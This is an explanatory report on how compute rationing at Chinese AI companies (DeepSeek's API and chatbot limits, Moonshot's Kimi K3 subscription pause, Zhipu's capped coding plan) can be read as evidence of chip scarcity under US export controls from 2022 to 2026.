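# Capacity shortages at Chinese AI firms as signals of compute scarcity

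## What can a shortage at an AI company tell outsiders about its computing power?

An AI company has a capacity shortage when customers want to use its models more than its computers can support. The company may then ration use by stopping sales of new credit, setting quotas, slowing the service down or raising prices. Chinese AI companies took such steps between 2024 and December 2026, and analysts abroad have read them as signs of how much computing power, or compute, those companies have. Analysts pay attention to these signs because the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China and nobody outside the companies can count the chips they use. Most analysts are less interested in the service itself than in whether a company that cannot keep up with its users also lacks the compute to build its next model.

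An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Examples include Nvidia's H200, a graphics processing unit (GPU), and Huawei's Ascend, a Chinese counterpart. Training a model means using these chips to create or improve it by processing large amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models mostly on Nvidia's H800 and H20 chips, according to *The H20 Problem*, an analysis from the Washington think tank IFP. Training compute includes experiments as well as the final run, so a team that tries twenty designs and abandons nineteen has used training compute on all twenty.

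Inference is running a trained model to answer requests. To answer a chatbot user, the chips produce the reply one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often only part of a word. Serving capacity is the amount of inference a provider can deliver at one moment. If a group of servers can produce 100,000 tokens a second and each user needs 50 a second, the group can serve 2,000 people at once. When more people arrive, some have to wait or everyone's answers slow down.

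Many of these requests come from other companies' software through an API, the interface that lets a developer send requests to a model and pay by use. A hotel-booking site, for example, might pass its guests' questions to a model and pay from credit bought in advance. When a provider stops accepting credit purchases, called top-ups, as DeepSeek did in February 2025, it holds back new demand.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on lasting assets. A company that buys 1,000 servers records capex, but if it rents them by the hour, it usually records a running cost instead. A company can therefore add computing power by renting while its capex falls.

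### Why outsiders cannot count the chips

Private companies don't have to publish accounts, and listed ones generally report how much they spend but not the number of chips. Rental makes a company's computing power even harder to estimate, because a rented chip belongs to a cloud provider that may have several customers. Even a complete list of who owns which chips would not show who trains on them.

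Some of the rented chips are outside China. American law allowed Chinese firms to rent chips abroad until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, had concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a company in Shanghai could use a restricted chip in Malaysia over a network, even though a supplier needed a licence to ship the same chip to Shanghai.

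Even the US government had limited knowledge of the computing power that Chinese firms rented overseas. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the bureau's enforcement arm was still listing the countries where Chinese firms used Nvidia chips remotely. The review followed the July release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that scored close to the best American systems. A White House official had accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia hardware illegally and of using more of it through an unnamed party in Thailand. Earlier counts of overseas rental by outsiders, who lack the agency's legal powers, therefore deserve wide margins of error.

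Smuggled chips are even harder to count. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of its public evidence comes from customs records, in which China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation, since China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, and the customs category also includes ordinary servers. The evidence for AI chips is the price of shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia, which averaged roughly $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far too much for ordinary machines. This is fairly strong evidence that expensive AI hardware reached China, but it does not show which companies received it or how they used it.

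### The export controls, 2022 to 2026

The export controls are the main reason to suspect a shortage in the first place. They have changed often, and in both directions:

- October 2022: The United States began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to anywhere in China. Nvidia went on to sell the H800, a modified version of its H100, for nearly seven months before Washington blocked it, by IFP's account.
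- October 2023: A second rule, in force from 17 November, kept the China-wide requirement and changed the performance limits, as *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. The new limits caught the H800 and the similar A800. The rule also extended licensing to Chinese companies' operations abroad, a point the bureau confirmed on 31 May 2026, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).
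- April 2025: Washington required a licence for the H20, a much weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. It approved licensed sales in July 2025, according to Introl's *AI Export Controls*, a guide from a data-centre contractor.
- January 2026: The bureau moved the stronger H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- 17 November 2026: Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China.
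- 19 November 2026: A rule on overseas rental took effect.

The January 2026 change, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to customers in the United States and requires an American laboratory to test the chips before export. It kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in third countries. A Chinese developer was therefore unlikely to get a licence to install H200s in its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could still rent them there from someone else.

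Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), carrying a Reuters report. In November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason for the halt in shipments and did not say whether it would last. Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, also limited supply by withholding approval for large-scale imports. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, while several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the preceding months. A shortage inside China in late 2026 may therefore be due as much to Chinese policy as to American policy.

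The overseas-rental rule closes much of the gap left by the 2009 opinion. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes how the rule works. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

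Compute counts as significant above 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The total includes all sites that operators have networked to work as one. Because the H200 falls below the 21,000 TPP ceiling in the January rule, it would take more than 570 chips of that class to reach the threshold. That is far fewer than the roughly 10,000 that individual internet companies had obtained, and a serious training project abroad would normally exceed the threshold.

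Data centres that were already providing this much compute to Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless they are US-based companies that file monthly reports.

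The rule cannot have caused any shortage before mid-November 2026, and existing rentals did not have to end on the day it took effect. But suppliers can act before a law requires them to. A week before the rule appeared, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia was holding its cloud partners to a 51% non-Chinese quota. Nanos and colleagues describe data-centre operators with Chinese tenants reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips after the rule appeared.

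### Four meanings of "shortage"

A report that a Chinese company is "short of chips" can describe four different situations, and they have different consequences for training.

The country may have too few chips, with Chinese developers together wanting more than imports, domestic production and smuggling can supply. When one company gets more chips, that mostly leaves fewer for the others. Such a shortage would normally lead to high prices. Downing gives a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips, although part of any such price pays the seller for the risk of prosecution.

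A company may have too few chips because it lacks money, a willing supplier or political favour. AsiaOne reports that Washington approved sales of H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. A start-up outside that group could be badly short of chips while its larger rivals had enough, so its complaints would be a poor guide to the supply across Chinese AI as a whole.

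A company may have plenty of chips but assign too few of them to serving users. Training and inference can often run on the same hardware, so if managers reserve most of it for training a new model, users will face queues and quotas while training continues unaffected. Outsiders would then be wrong to take the queues as a sign that the company is short of training compute.

Finally, a company may have too few chips of the right kind. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the links between them must be fast. Answering one user's question takes far fewer chips. Nvidia slowed the links in two of the chips it modified for China. Introl lists the A800's link speed at 400 gigabytes a second, down from 600 in the original A100, and the H800's at about 300, down from 900 in the H100. In the H20, also made for China, Nvidia cut the calculating power.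 A company with many H20s might serve its users without difficulty but struggle to train models, and its customers would see no shortage.

### How much a sign should change an opinion

A notice that API sales are closed could follow from any of the four situations, or simply from a burst of popularity. The likelihood ratio gives a way to express how much such a notice is worth. It states how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if the claim is false:

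likelihood ratio = probability of the sign if the claim is true ÷ probability of the sign if the claim is false

An analyst who starts with some odds on the claim (the prior odds) then multiplies them by this ratio to get the new odds (the posterior odds):

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In a hypothetical example, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that a company is short of training compute. Suppose also that companies with such a shortage close their API sales in 60% of ordinary months, and companies without one do so in 20%. A closure in an ordinary month then has a likelihood ratio of 60% divided by 20%, or 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 1 and the probability of a shortage to 75%. An ordinary month with sales open has a likelihood ratio of 40% divided by 80%, or one half, which lowers the probability from 50% to about 33%.

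Now suppose that the company has just released a very popular model. Demand would overwhelm almost any provider, so the chance of a closure might be 90% with a training shortage and 75% without one. The ratio is then only 1.2, and the closed sales page raises the probability of a training shortage from 50% to about 55%. A sign that is about equally likely under every explanation has a ratio close to 1, so it is weak evidence for any of them.

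The method also guards against counting the same evidence twice. Export controls are a good reason to start with fairly high prior odds that a Chinese developer is short of chips, but they should be counted only once, not again each time a company pauses sales. If a pause in sales, a founder's complaint and a newspaper story all stem from the same busy week, multiplying a separate likelihood ratio for each will greatly overstate the case. Evidence about training itself, such as a company postponing a model because it lacks chips, is more likely to have a high ratio, because a developer with ample training compute would seldom produce it.

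## Why did DeepSeek limit access in February 2025 and again in November 2026?

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, has twice restricted its service and told users that it was short of computing power. In February 2025, after a new model quickly made it famous, it stopped selling API credit for nearly three weeks. In November 2026, after months of rising use, it restricted its free chatbot but not its API. Demand exceeded DeepSeek's serving capacity both times, but the first episode is clearer evidence of a shortage because the company turned away customers who wanted to pay.

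### From R1's release to the reopening of sales

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, on 20 January 2025, less than two weeks after launching its chatbot app. Within three weeks of its launch, the app had 21 million daily users, according to Aicpb.com figures in Silicon UK's *DeepSeek Ends Promotional API Pricing Amidst Demand Surge*. That was roughly 14 times the 1.46 million that ChatGPT had at about the same age.

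DeepSeek first restricted sign-ups for its free chatbot in late January. Silicon UK attributes this to strong demand, but DeepSeek was also under attack, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Sudden Fame Strains Its Systems and Draws Attacks* (2025). Attackers can flood a service with fake requests or use software to open thousands of accounts. A company with plenty of chips might close registration just to block this traffic, so the sign-up limits are weak evidence of a compute shortage.

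The suspension of top-ups on Thursday 6 February had a clearer cause. In its English notice, reproduced in Engadget's *DeepSeek limits model access due to overwhelming server demand*, DeepSeek cited "current server resource constraints" and told customers they could still spend their existing balances. *DeepSeek Halts API Service as Chinese Developer of Hit Chatbot Runs Out* (Ning, 2025) reported the next day that the top-up button on the website was grey and did not respond.

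Promotional prices for the V3 model ended that same week. Silicon UK reports that the price of a million input tokens rose from $0.14 to $0.27 and that of a million output tokens from $0.27 to $1.10, and it attributes the increase to the surge in demand. However, Ning reports that the discount was set to end at midnight on 8 February, so DeepSeek may have planned the increase before the surge began.

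Sales reopened on 25 February, 19 days after they had stopped, but a DeepSeek representative warned in the company's verified WeChat group that server resources would remain tight during the daytime, The Japan Times reported.

### How closing top-ups limits demand

While sales are open, API customers can always buy more credit. Once a provider stops selling credit but honours existing balances, the work that it still owes has an upper limit:

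maximum tokens still to serve = unspent credit ÷ price per token

If customers hold $1 million in credit and spend it all on V3's output, they can buy about 3.7 trillion tokens at the promotional price of $0.27 per million, but only about 900 billion at $1.10. Because credit is held as money, the February price increase reduced the number of tokens DeepSeek owed on credit it had already sold.

Halting credit sales reduces the load only gradually, as customers' balances run out. Customers with large balances can send as many requests on the first day as they did before, and users of a free chatbot need no credit. New customers cannot start because they have no credit to use. The alternative was to keep selling and let everyone's requests slow down or fail, and DeepSeek said in its notice that it wanted to avoid disrupting its customers' operations.

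DeepSeek probably gave up profitable business by limiting access. 智东西 (2025), a Chinese technology news site, reported figures that the company published for one day in late February. Costs were $87,072, and revenue would have been $562,027 if DeepSeek had charged R1's price for every token. Actual revenue was much lower because the website and app were free, V3 cost less than R1, and DeepSeek charged less at night. Even so, the gap is wide enough that full-price API sales should have comfortably covered their running costs. A company with idle servers, or one that could rent more within days, would have had good reason to keep selling.

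The suspension is therefore strong evidence that DeepSeek lacked serving capacity in February 2025, though the reason is less certain. Export controls may have made extra chips hard to get, but few companies anywhere could have multiplied their servers within a month of an unexpected success.

### What the night discounts revealed

The day after sales reopened, DeepSeek began offering 50% off V3 and 75% off R1 between 12:30 a.m. and 8:30 a.m. Beijing time. It did this to reduce spikes in demand, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Slashes Off-Peak Prices to Balance Out AI Demand* (2025). Aaj's *DeepSeek introduces discounted off-peak pricing for AI model developers* (2025) notes that these hours fall in the working day in Europe and the United States. DeepSeek's app had topped download charts in more than 140 markets, but its servers were quiet during these hours, so most of the load evidently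 came from China.

DeepSeek confirmed the pattern a few days later in an overview of its inference system, which the cloud company Atlas Cloud reposted. DeepSeek ran inference on all of its nodes (servers with several chips each) at peak daytime hours and moved some of them to research and training at night.

A provider needs enough capacity for its busiest hours, so it can have a shortage even when average daily demand is below capacity. For example, a service that can handle 100 requests a second might receive 150 during a 12-hour day and 30 at night. Average demand is 90, but during the day the service must delay or refuse a third of its requests. A night discount helps because some work can wait. A business that wants 10,000 documents summarized by morning can run the job at 2 a.m. without the provider adding chips.

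### The V4 notice of April 2026

Between the two episodes, DeepSeek linked its limited service to a shortage of advanced chips. On 24 April 2026 it released a preview of V4 in two sizes, Pro and the smaller Flash. According to the Reuters journalist Baptista, DeepSeek said Pro could cost up to 12 times as much as Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity". It added that Pro's price could drop sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes were in use at scale, which it expected in the second half of the year. A supernode is a large group of chips linked fast enough to work as one machine.

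The exact English wording is uncertain because DeepSeek's English release notice does not include the sentence about capacity, so the quotation depends on Reuters' version. Baptista applies the constraint to Pro alone. Chow and Chen, in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, apply it to V4 as a whole and describe it as a problem of throughput, the number of tokens a system can process in a given time. Both versions describe a shortage in serving V4, and neither mentions training. The expected relief was also for serving, since Huawei said that its supernodes were fully adapted to V4 for inference.

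The price gap between Pro and Flash supports DeepSeek's explanation. Pro uses 49 billion parameters (the model's internal numbers) for each token and Flash uses 13 billion, according to DeepSeek's release notice. The computation per token is roughly proportional to that figure, so Pro needs nearly four times as much. Pro is also five to six times as large in total, so it takes up more memory. But Pro's price is up to 12 times as high, which is more than either difference would suggest. One would expect this if DeepSeek was also using the price to hold back demand.

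Later prices make the evidence harder to interpret. In May, DeepSeek made a 75% promotional discount on Pro permanent, which cut the top rate from 24 yuan per million tokens to 6. Digital Pakistan, citing Reuters, noted that DeepSeek did not say whether a better supply of Ascend chips had made this possible. By August the price had risen again. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, Pro's output cost 27 yuan per million tokens at peak times and 13.5 yuan at other times, while Flash's cost 9 and 4.5 yuan.

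Pro therefore cost three times as much as Flash in August, which is close to the difference in how much computation they need. The extra charge for scarce high-end capacity had largely gone. Instead, both models cost double during DeepSeek's busy hours, which ran from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing, Monday to Friday. The lower prices at lunchtime and on weekends suggest that people at work in China were causing the peaks. By then DeepSeek seems to have been short of capacity for both models during office hours.

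Huawei could offer only limited help. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and that Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power per year as Nvidia. The main bottleneck in production is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. DeepSeek would have had to compete with other Chinese buyers for a small supply.

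### The outages of autumn 2026

On 15 October 2026 DeepSeek's service failed at 8:11 a.m. and did not fully recover until 1:04 p.m., covering the whole morning peak. 刘 (2026) reported in *宕机近5小时，DeepSeek发放补偿，有人领到上千元*, for the Shanghai business outlet Yicai, that the company gave no cause. DeepSeek promised to remove "single-point dependencies", components whose failure can bring down a whole system. It also gave API customers credit equal to what they had spent in the previous week.

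Outside specialists disagreed about how much a chip shortage was to blame. Tian Feng, the head of a research institute, argued in *DeepSeek宕机5小时* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), that DeepSeek had little capacity to spare. He cited the peak pricing and a cap of 20 simultaneous requests per account during the test of a new model, V4.1 Flash. If DeepSeek tested new models on the servers that ran its live service, each launch would use some of its spare capacity. But Tian warned against blaming every failure on a launch, because DeepSeek releases something every month or two and some failures will inevitably coincide with a release by chance.

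An unnamed executive at an AI cloud provider agreed that computing power was very tight but thought that weak operations were probably the largest factor. That explanation fits the October failure better, because a provider that is short of chips can limit or refuse requests and keep the rest of the service running. DeepSeek's promise about single-point dependencies also fits it. The outage could have lasted as long as it did without a chip shortage, since engineers have to reload the models after a crash and let traffic back gradually, while impatient users add to the load by resending their requests.

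Counts of the smaller faults vary. *因算力不足DeepSeek限定对话额度，近期故障了10次* (2026), from the Guangzhou newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily (南方都市报), lists ten between the start of October and 15 November, while TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026) gives eight. Most lasted from a few minutes to a few tens of minutes, and some affected only the search tool.

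The V4.1 Flash API was available 99.46% of the time from August to October, or down for about 12 hours in three months, according to *算力承压* (2026), from the technology site IT Home (IT之家). If DeepSeek's status page counted the 15 October failure in full, that failure would account for about 40% of the downtime. Because a single engineering fault can cause so much of the downtime, the availability figure is weak evidence of how many chips DeepSeek had.

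### The limits of November 2026

From Sunday 15 November, people using DeepSeek's free app and website began to meet new limits. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) describes three:

- A daily quota, which some users reached in less than two hours.
- A maximum of about 40,000 characters for a single input.
- The closure of long conversations after seven days without activity, or after only 72 hours for some users.

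DeepSeek also told some users that it could read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of a long file, according to 财新网's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026), an analysis from the business magazine Caixin. That limit is 1% of the one-million-token context (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) that DeepSeek had made standard on all its official services in April.

DeepSeek told users on screen that it had "insufficient computing power" when it closed an old chat, and that its servers were busy when they reached the daily quota. It published no general announcement and no date for lifting the limits. The on-screen messages are better evidence than an outsider's guess because they come from the company, but they do not explain what else was using the chips. An industry insider told Yicai that DeepSeek might have to choose between training, its paid API and free chat.

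Paying developers kept their access. Yicai's (第一财经) longer report in Chinese, *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026), explains that the API has separate limits and charges by use. DeepSeek also encouraged paid use by opening the app's web search, file reading and voice features to API customers on 13 November, two days before the limits on free chatbot use appeared.

That timing suggests a commercial motive, but a capacity shortage is the more likely immediate cause. As of 17 November, DeepSeek had no subscription to sell, and some frustrated users said they would gladly pay for the app but could not. Subscriptions may still follow, since a developer had found code for managing quotas on DeepSeek's website, along with references to a "coding plan". A company that intends to sell subscriptions has a reason to make its free version less generous.

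Lack of money is a less likely explanation. Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan in October, and investors expected most of it to go into computing infrastructure. Even if chips were easy to obtain, the company could hardly have turned that money into working servers by mid-November.

### Why long chats use so much memory

Several of the November limits affected long texts, which take up a lot of chip memory. For each new token, a language model looks back over the earlier ones in a calculation called attention. Every earlier token has a key, a list of numbers that helps determine how relevant it is, and a value, a list that holds the information it contributes. Recalculating all of these for every new token would be very wasteful, so the server keeps them in the chips' memory. This store of intermediate results is the key-value cache. In a simple design, its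 size is:

cache size = 2 × layers × numbers per key × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 counts the key and the value for each token. A layer is one of the model's successive stages of calculation. A hypothetical model with 60 layers, 1,024 numbers per key and 2 bytes per number needs about 0.25 megabytes per token, so a chat of 10,000 tokens takes up 2.5 gigabytes and a chat of 100,000 tokens takes up 25 gigabytes. If a server has 500 gigabytes free after loading the model, it can hold 200 of the shorter chats at once or 20 of the longer ones. DeepSeek compresses the cache in V4, so its real figures are much smaller, but a longer chat still needs more memory.

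According to an analysis cited by Southern Metropolis Daily, DeepSeek closed inactive chats to free chip memory for active users. This is probably only part of the explanation, because an inactive chat does not have to stay in chip memory. In 2025 DeepSeek described a file system that keeps caches on solid-state drives, which are much cheaper than chip memory. According to DeepSeek's *open infra index*, each machine could read caches back at more than 40 gigabytes a second at peak. At that speed, the 25-gigabyte cache in the example would load in under a second.

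The greater load probably comes when the user returns to an old chat. The server must then fetch or recalculate the cache for the whole conversation and hold it in chip memory while the new exchange continues. A user who has to start a new chat begins with an almost empty cache. The limits on inputs and files also save memory by keeping the cache small, and they reduce the text the model must process.

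### Sudden fame and sustained growth

DeepSeek's growth in 2026 is visible on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies and publishes weekly token counts.

| Week in 2026 | DeepSeek tokens on OpenRouter | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Late July to early August | 7.22 trillion | IT之家 |
| Week of 14 September | 15.8 trillion | 第一财经 |
| 19–25 October | 33.6 trillion | IT之家 |
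| 9–15 November | 59.2 trillion | 第一财经 |

The last three figures are for V4.1 Flash. The first must be for earlier models, since V4.1 Flash came out on 10 September. The weekly total nearly quadrupled between mid-September and mid-November, doubling about every four weeks.

IT Home also reports that the October figure was 801% higher than the week before. That would put the previous week at less than 4 trillion tokens, far below the September total. The November ranking lists the model as "V4.1 Flash 1017", so OpenRouter probably began listing a new version around 17 October. If so, much of the 801% increase would come from developers switching versions.

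OpenRouter's counts are a better measure of DeepSeek's popularity than of the load on its servers. They leave out the free chatbot and developers who use DeepSeek's API directly, and OpenRouter can send requests for an openly available model to other companies that run it. Still, direct use of the API probably rose too, and the free chatbot competed with it for capacity.

The 2026 shortage is somewhat better evidence than the 2025 one that chips were hard for DeepSeek to obtain. Demand jumped within weeks in early 2025, but DeepSeek had months of warning in 2026, which would have given a company that could easily buy or rent chips time to add more.

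In February 2025, DeepSeek could not meet demand even from customers who were ready to pay. The November 2026 shortage, however, affected a free service. People will use a free chatbot for tasks that they would never pay for, so a provider with many more chips might still set quotas. The November limits show that DeepSeek could not, or would not, keep up its earlier standard of free service alongside its other uses of computing power. Its total capacity had not necessarily fallen, and it was probably processing far more tokens than in 2025.

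A paid plan for the chatbot would make a later shortage easier to interpret. If subscribers paying well above the cost of serving them also ran into tight quotas, DeepSeek would again be turning away profitable business. If the queues disappeared once people had to pay, the November 2026 shortage would look more like a result of offering the service for free.

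## Do other Chinese and American providers also ration access?

Providers in both countries have rationed their services. In China, Moonshot AI stopped selling new subscriptions to its Kimi assistant in July 2026, and Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, capped sales of its coding plan for about six months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also set quotas or delayed products for lack of capacity, although American export controls do not stop them from buying Nvidia's best chips. Rationing is therefore weak evidence that export controls are hurting a company, though how long it lasts and which customers it turns away can make the evidence stronger.

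### Moonshot's pause of July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, or on 17 July according to Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026). It suspended new subscriptions on the evening of 19 July. In an English post on X, the company wrote that demand over the previous 48 hours had "pushed close to the limits of our current capacity" and that "Our GPUs are feeling it" (Shen, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, 2026). Moonshot promised to add capacity as fast as it could and to reopen subscriptions in batches.

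The Chinese notice is more direct. Its heading uses the phrase 算力紧缺, "compute shortage", and it ends with an apology to people whose experience fell short of what they had hoped for. 杨 (2026) reproduces it in full in *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅*. In both languages, Moonshot described demand as approaching the limit, while many headlines described it as overwhelming the limit. The headlines were probably closer to what users experienced. *Kimi K3其实“贱卖”了* (超聚焦, 2026), a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes queues, interrupted tasks and slow replies within two days of the launch.

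Moonshot suspended only new consumer subscriptions, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026). Existing subscribers could still renew and upgrade, and developers could still use K3 through the API. Business customers of the API brought in more than 70% of revenue, according to *Kimi刚登顶，就跟Anthropic学坏了* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Moonshot therefore protected its main source of revenue by restricting new consumer subscriptions instead of API access.

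Moonshot wrote in the Chinese notice that it would put all its existing computing power into serving current subscribers. It probably meant only the machines that already served Kimi's subscribers, because it had not cut off its API customers, as a literal reading would imply. The statement is therefore not evidence that Moonshot had halted training, or of how many chips it kept for research.

The length of the pause is uncertain. New users still could not subscribe when 超聚焦's column appeared on DoNews on 23 July, four days after Moonshot announced the pause, and the company had named no date for a full reopening. Confusion over pricing may have prolonged the pause. Moonshot had announced that new customers must buy the general Kimi membership and the coding service separately. It briefly displayed the new plans, withdrew them after complaints, and admitted on 20 July that it had not explained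 the change clearly. For at least part of that week, the company therefore had no settled product to sell, regardless of its server capacity.

### Why K3 was hard to serve

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. DeepSeek's V4 Pro uses 49 billion, so K3 needs roughly twice as much computation per token.

The model's total size also matters, because a server has to keep all the parameters in fast memory even though it uses only some of them for any one token. The weights (the file of parameters) that Moonshot published on 27 July came to 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy of K3 fills at least 12 of them, more than the eight in a standard Nvidia server, before any data about a user's conversation is stored. Moonshot therefore had to find whole groups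 of well-connected chips, rather than a few spare ones, to add capacity.

Shen reports that many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. A shortage can cause this, because a provider that serves twice as many users on the same servers gives each about half the speed.

But a large model on modest chips would be slow even with few users. K3 also tended to recheck its own work repeatedly, according to 虎嗅网, which made people wait longer however fast the tokens arrived. Timing the same request at 3 p.m. and 3 a.m. in Beijing could separate these causes. If the delay disappears at night, the likely cause is crowding; otherwise, it is the model or the hardware.

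### Before and after K3

Moonshot's capacity was tight well before July. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026), citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, reported in March that API quotas had quickly tightened after the release of an earlier model, K2.5. These quotas limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute. Some business clients had made spending commitments and prepaid guarantees worth tens of millions of dollars to secure priority.

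The prepayments are better evidence of a shortage than most company notices, since they show what customers were willing to pay to avoid a queue. They also show that Moonshot had warning. According to 虎嗅网, its annual recurring revenue (current sales scaled up to a year) passed $100 million in March and $300 million in mid-June, and it had raised more than $3.9 billion in total. Despite this growth and funding, it had too little capacity ready for its most important launch. Difficulty getting chips would explain the shortfall, but so would underestimating K3's popularity, and Moonshot did write that demand had gone far beyond its forecast.

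A second episode in October had a different cause, at least in part. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 24 October and apologized two days later for throttling it and needlessly using up subscribers' quotas, according to *Kimi就K3.1 Pro限流致歉* (2026) from the news portal ifeng (凤凰网). It reset everyone's usage and gave back a quarter of the monthly allowance, about a week's worth. It also shortened the model's output and reduced the number of sub-agents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of a task. "The problem was ours," the company wrote in Chinese. Wasteful software had increased the load on the chips, so engineers could reduce some of it without buying anything.

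### Zhipu's capped sales

Zhipu sells the GLM Coding Plan, a monthly subscription that lets programmers use its GLM models inside coding tools. On 21 January 2026 it announced that from 23 January it would limit new subscriptions to 20% of the current daily number. Bloomberg's *China AI firm Zhipu limits coding agent access as demand soars* reports that a new model, GLM-4.7, had brought a surge of users and what Zhipu described as temporary constraints on computing resources.

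Zhipu's cap was still in place six months later. *2026国内AI编程订阅横评*, a self-published comparison of coding subscriptions by 天天时讯广角 (2026), reports that on 28 July Zhipu was still releasing a fixed stock of subscriptions at 10:00 each morning. Zhipu lifted the cap on 31 July, 189 days after imposing it.

In the meantime Zhipu had used almost every other form of rationing too:

- On 12 February it raised the plan's price by at least 30% for new subscribers, to accommodate a rapid increase in users, as Li and Cash (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*, reported for Reuters.
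- In April it stopped automatic renewal of older plans that had no weekly quota, according to 凤凰网's *智谱GLM Coding Plan订阅回归* (2026). Zhipu described this as a way to unify its plans and improve the product.
- By late July it counted use of its newest models at three times the standard rate between 14:00 and 18:00 Beijing time, according to 天天时讯广角. Those hours match the afternoon peak in DeepSeek's pricing.

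Zhipu attributed the reopening to its growing infrastructure. 吕 (2026), in *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅*, adds that the company had gone ahead with a data centre of about one gigawatt that uses only Chinese-designed AI chips. That would be a very large site, but the figure is for a construction project, and it is unclear how much of it was running by the end of July.

More computing power only partly explains Zhipu's reopening, because the company also charged much higher prices. *智谱入驻天猫卖Token，Pro档月费涨至538元，为原价3.6倍* (2026), a software-generated item on the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that the monthly fee for the Pro plan rose to 538 yuan, 3.6 times the original price.

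| Plan | Earlier in 2026 | September 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 49 yuan | 118 yuan | 2.4 times |
| Pro | 149 yuan | 538 yuan | 3.6 times |
| Max | 469 yuan | 1,078 yuan | 2.3 times |

The old and new plans measure use differently, so the change in price per token may be larger or smaller than these fees suggest. Still, fewer people will subscribe at more than double the price, so a company can then stop listing a plan as "sold out" without adding much hardware. The higher price had partly replaced the daily cap as a way to limit demand.

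Zhipu's later behaviour suggests that its supply had really improved. It took 30% off annual plans and 20% off quarterly ones until 15 August, though the cheapest plan, Lite, still cost about 83 yuan a month, well above the old price of 49 yuan. On 2 September it opened a shop on Tmall, Alibaba's retail site, and it would be unlikely to seek new customers there if it could not serve its existing ones.

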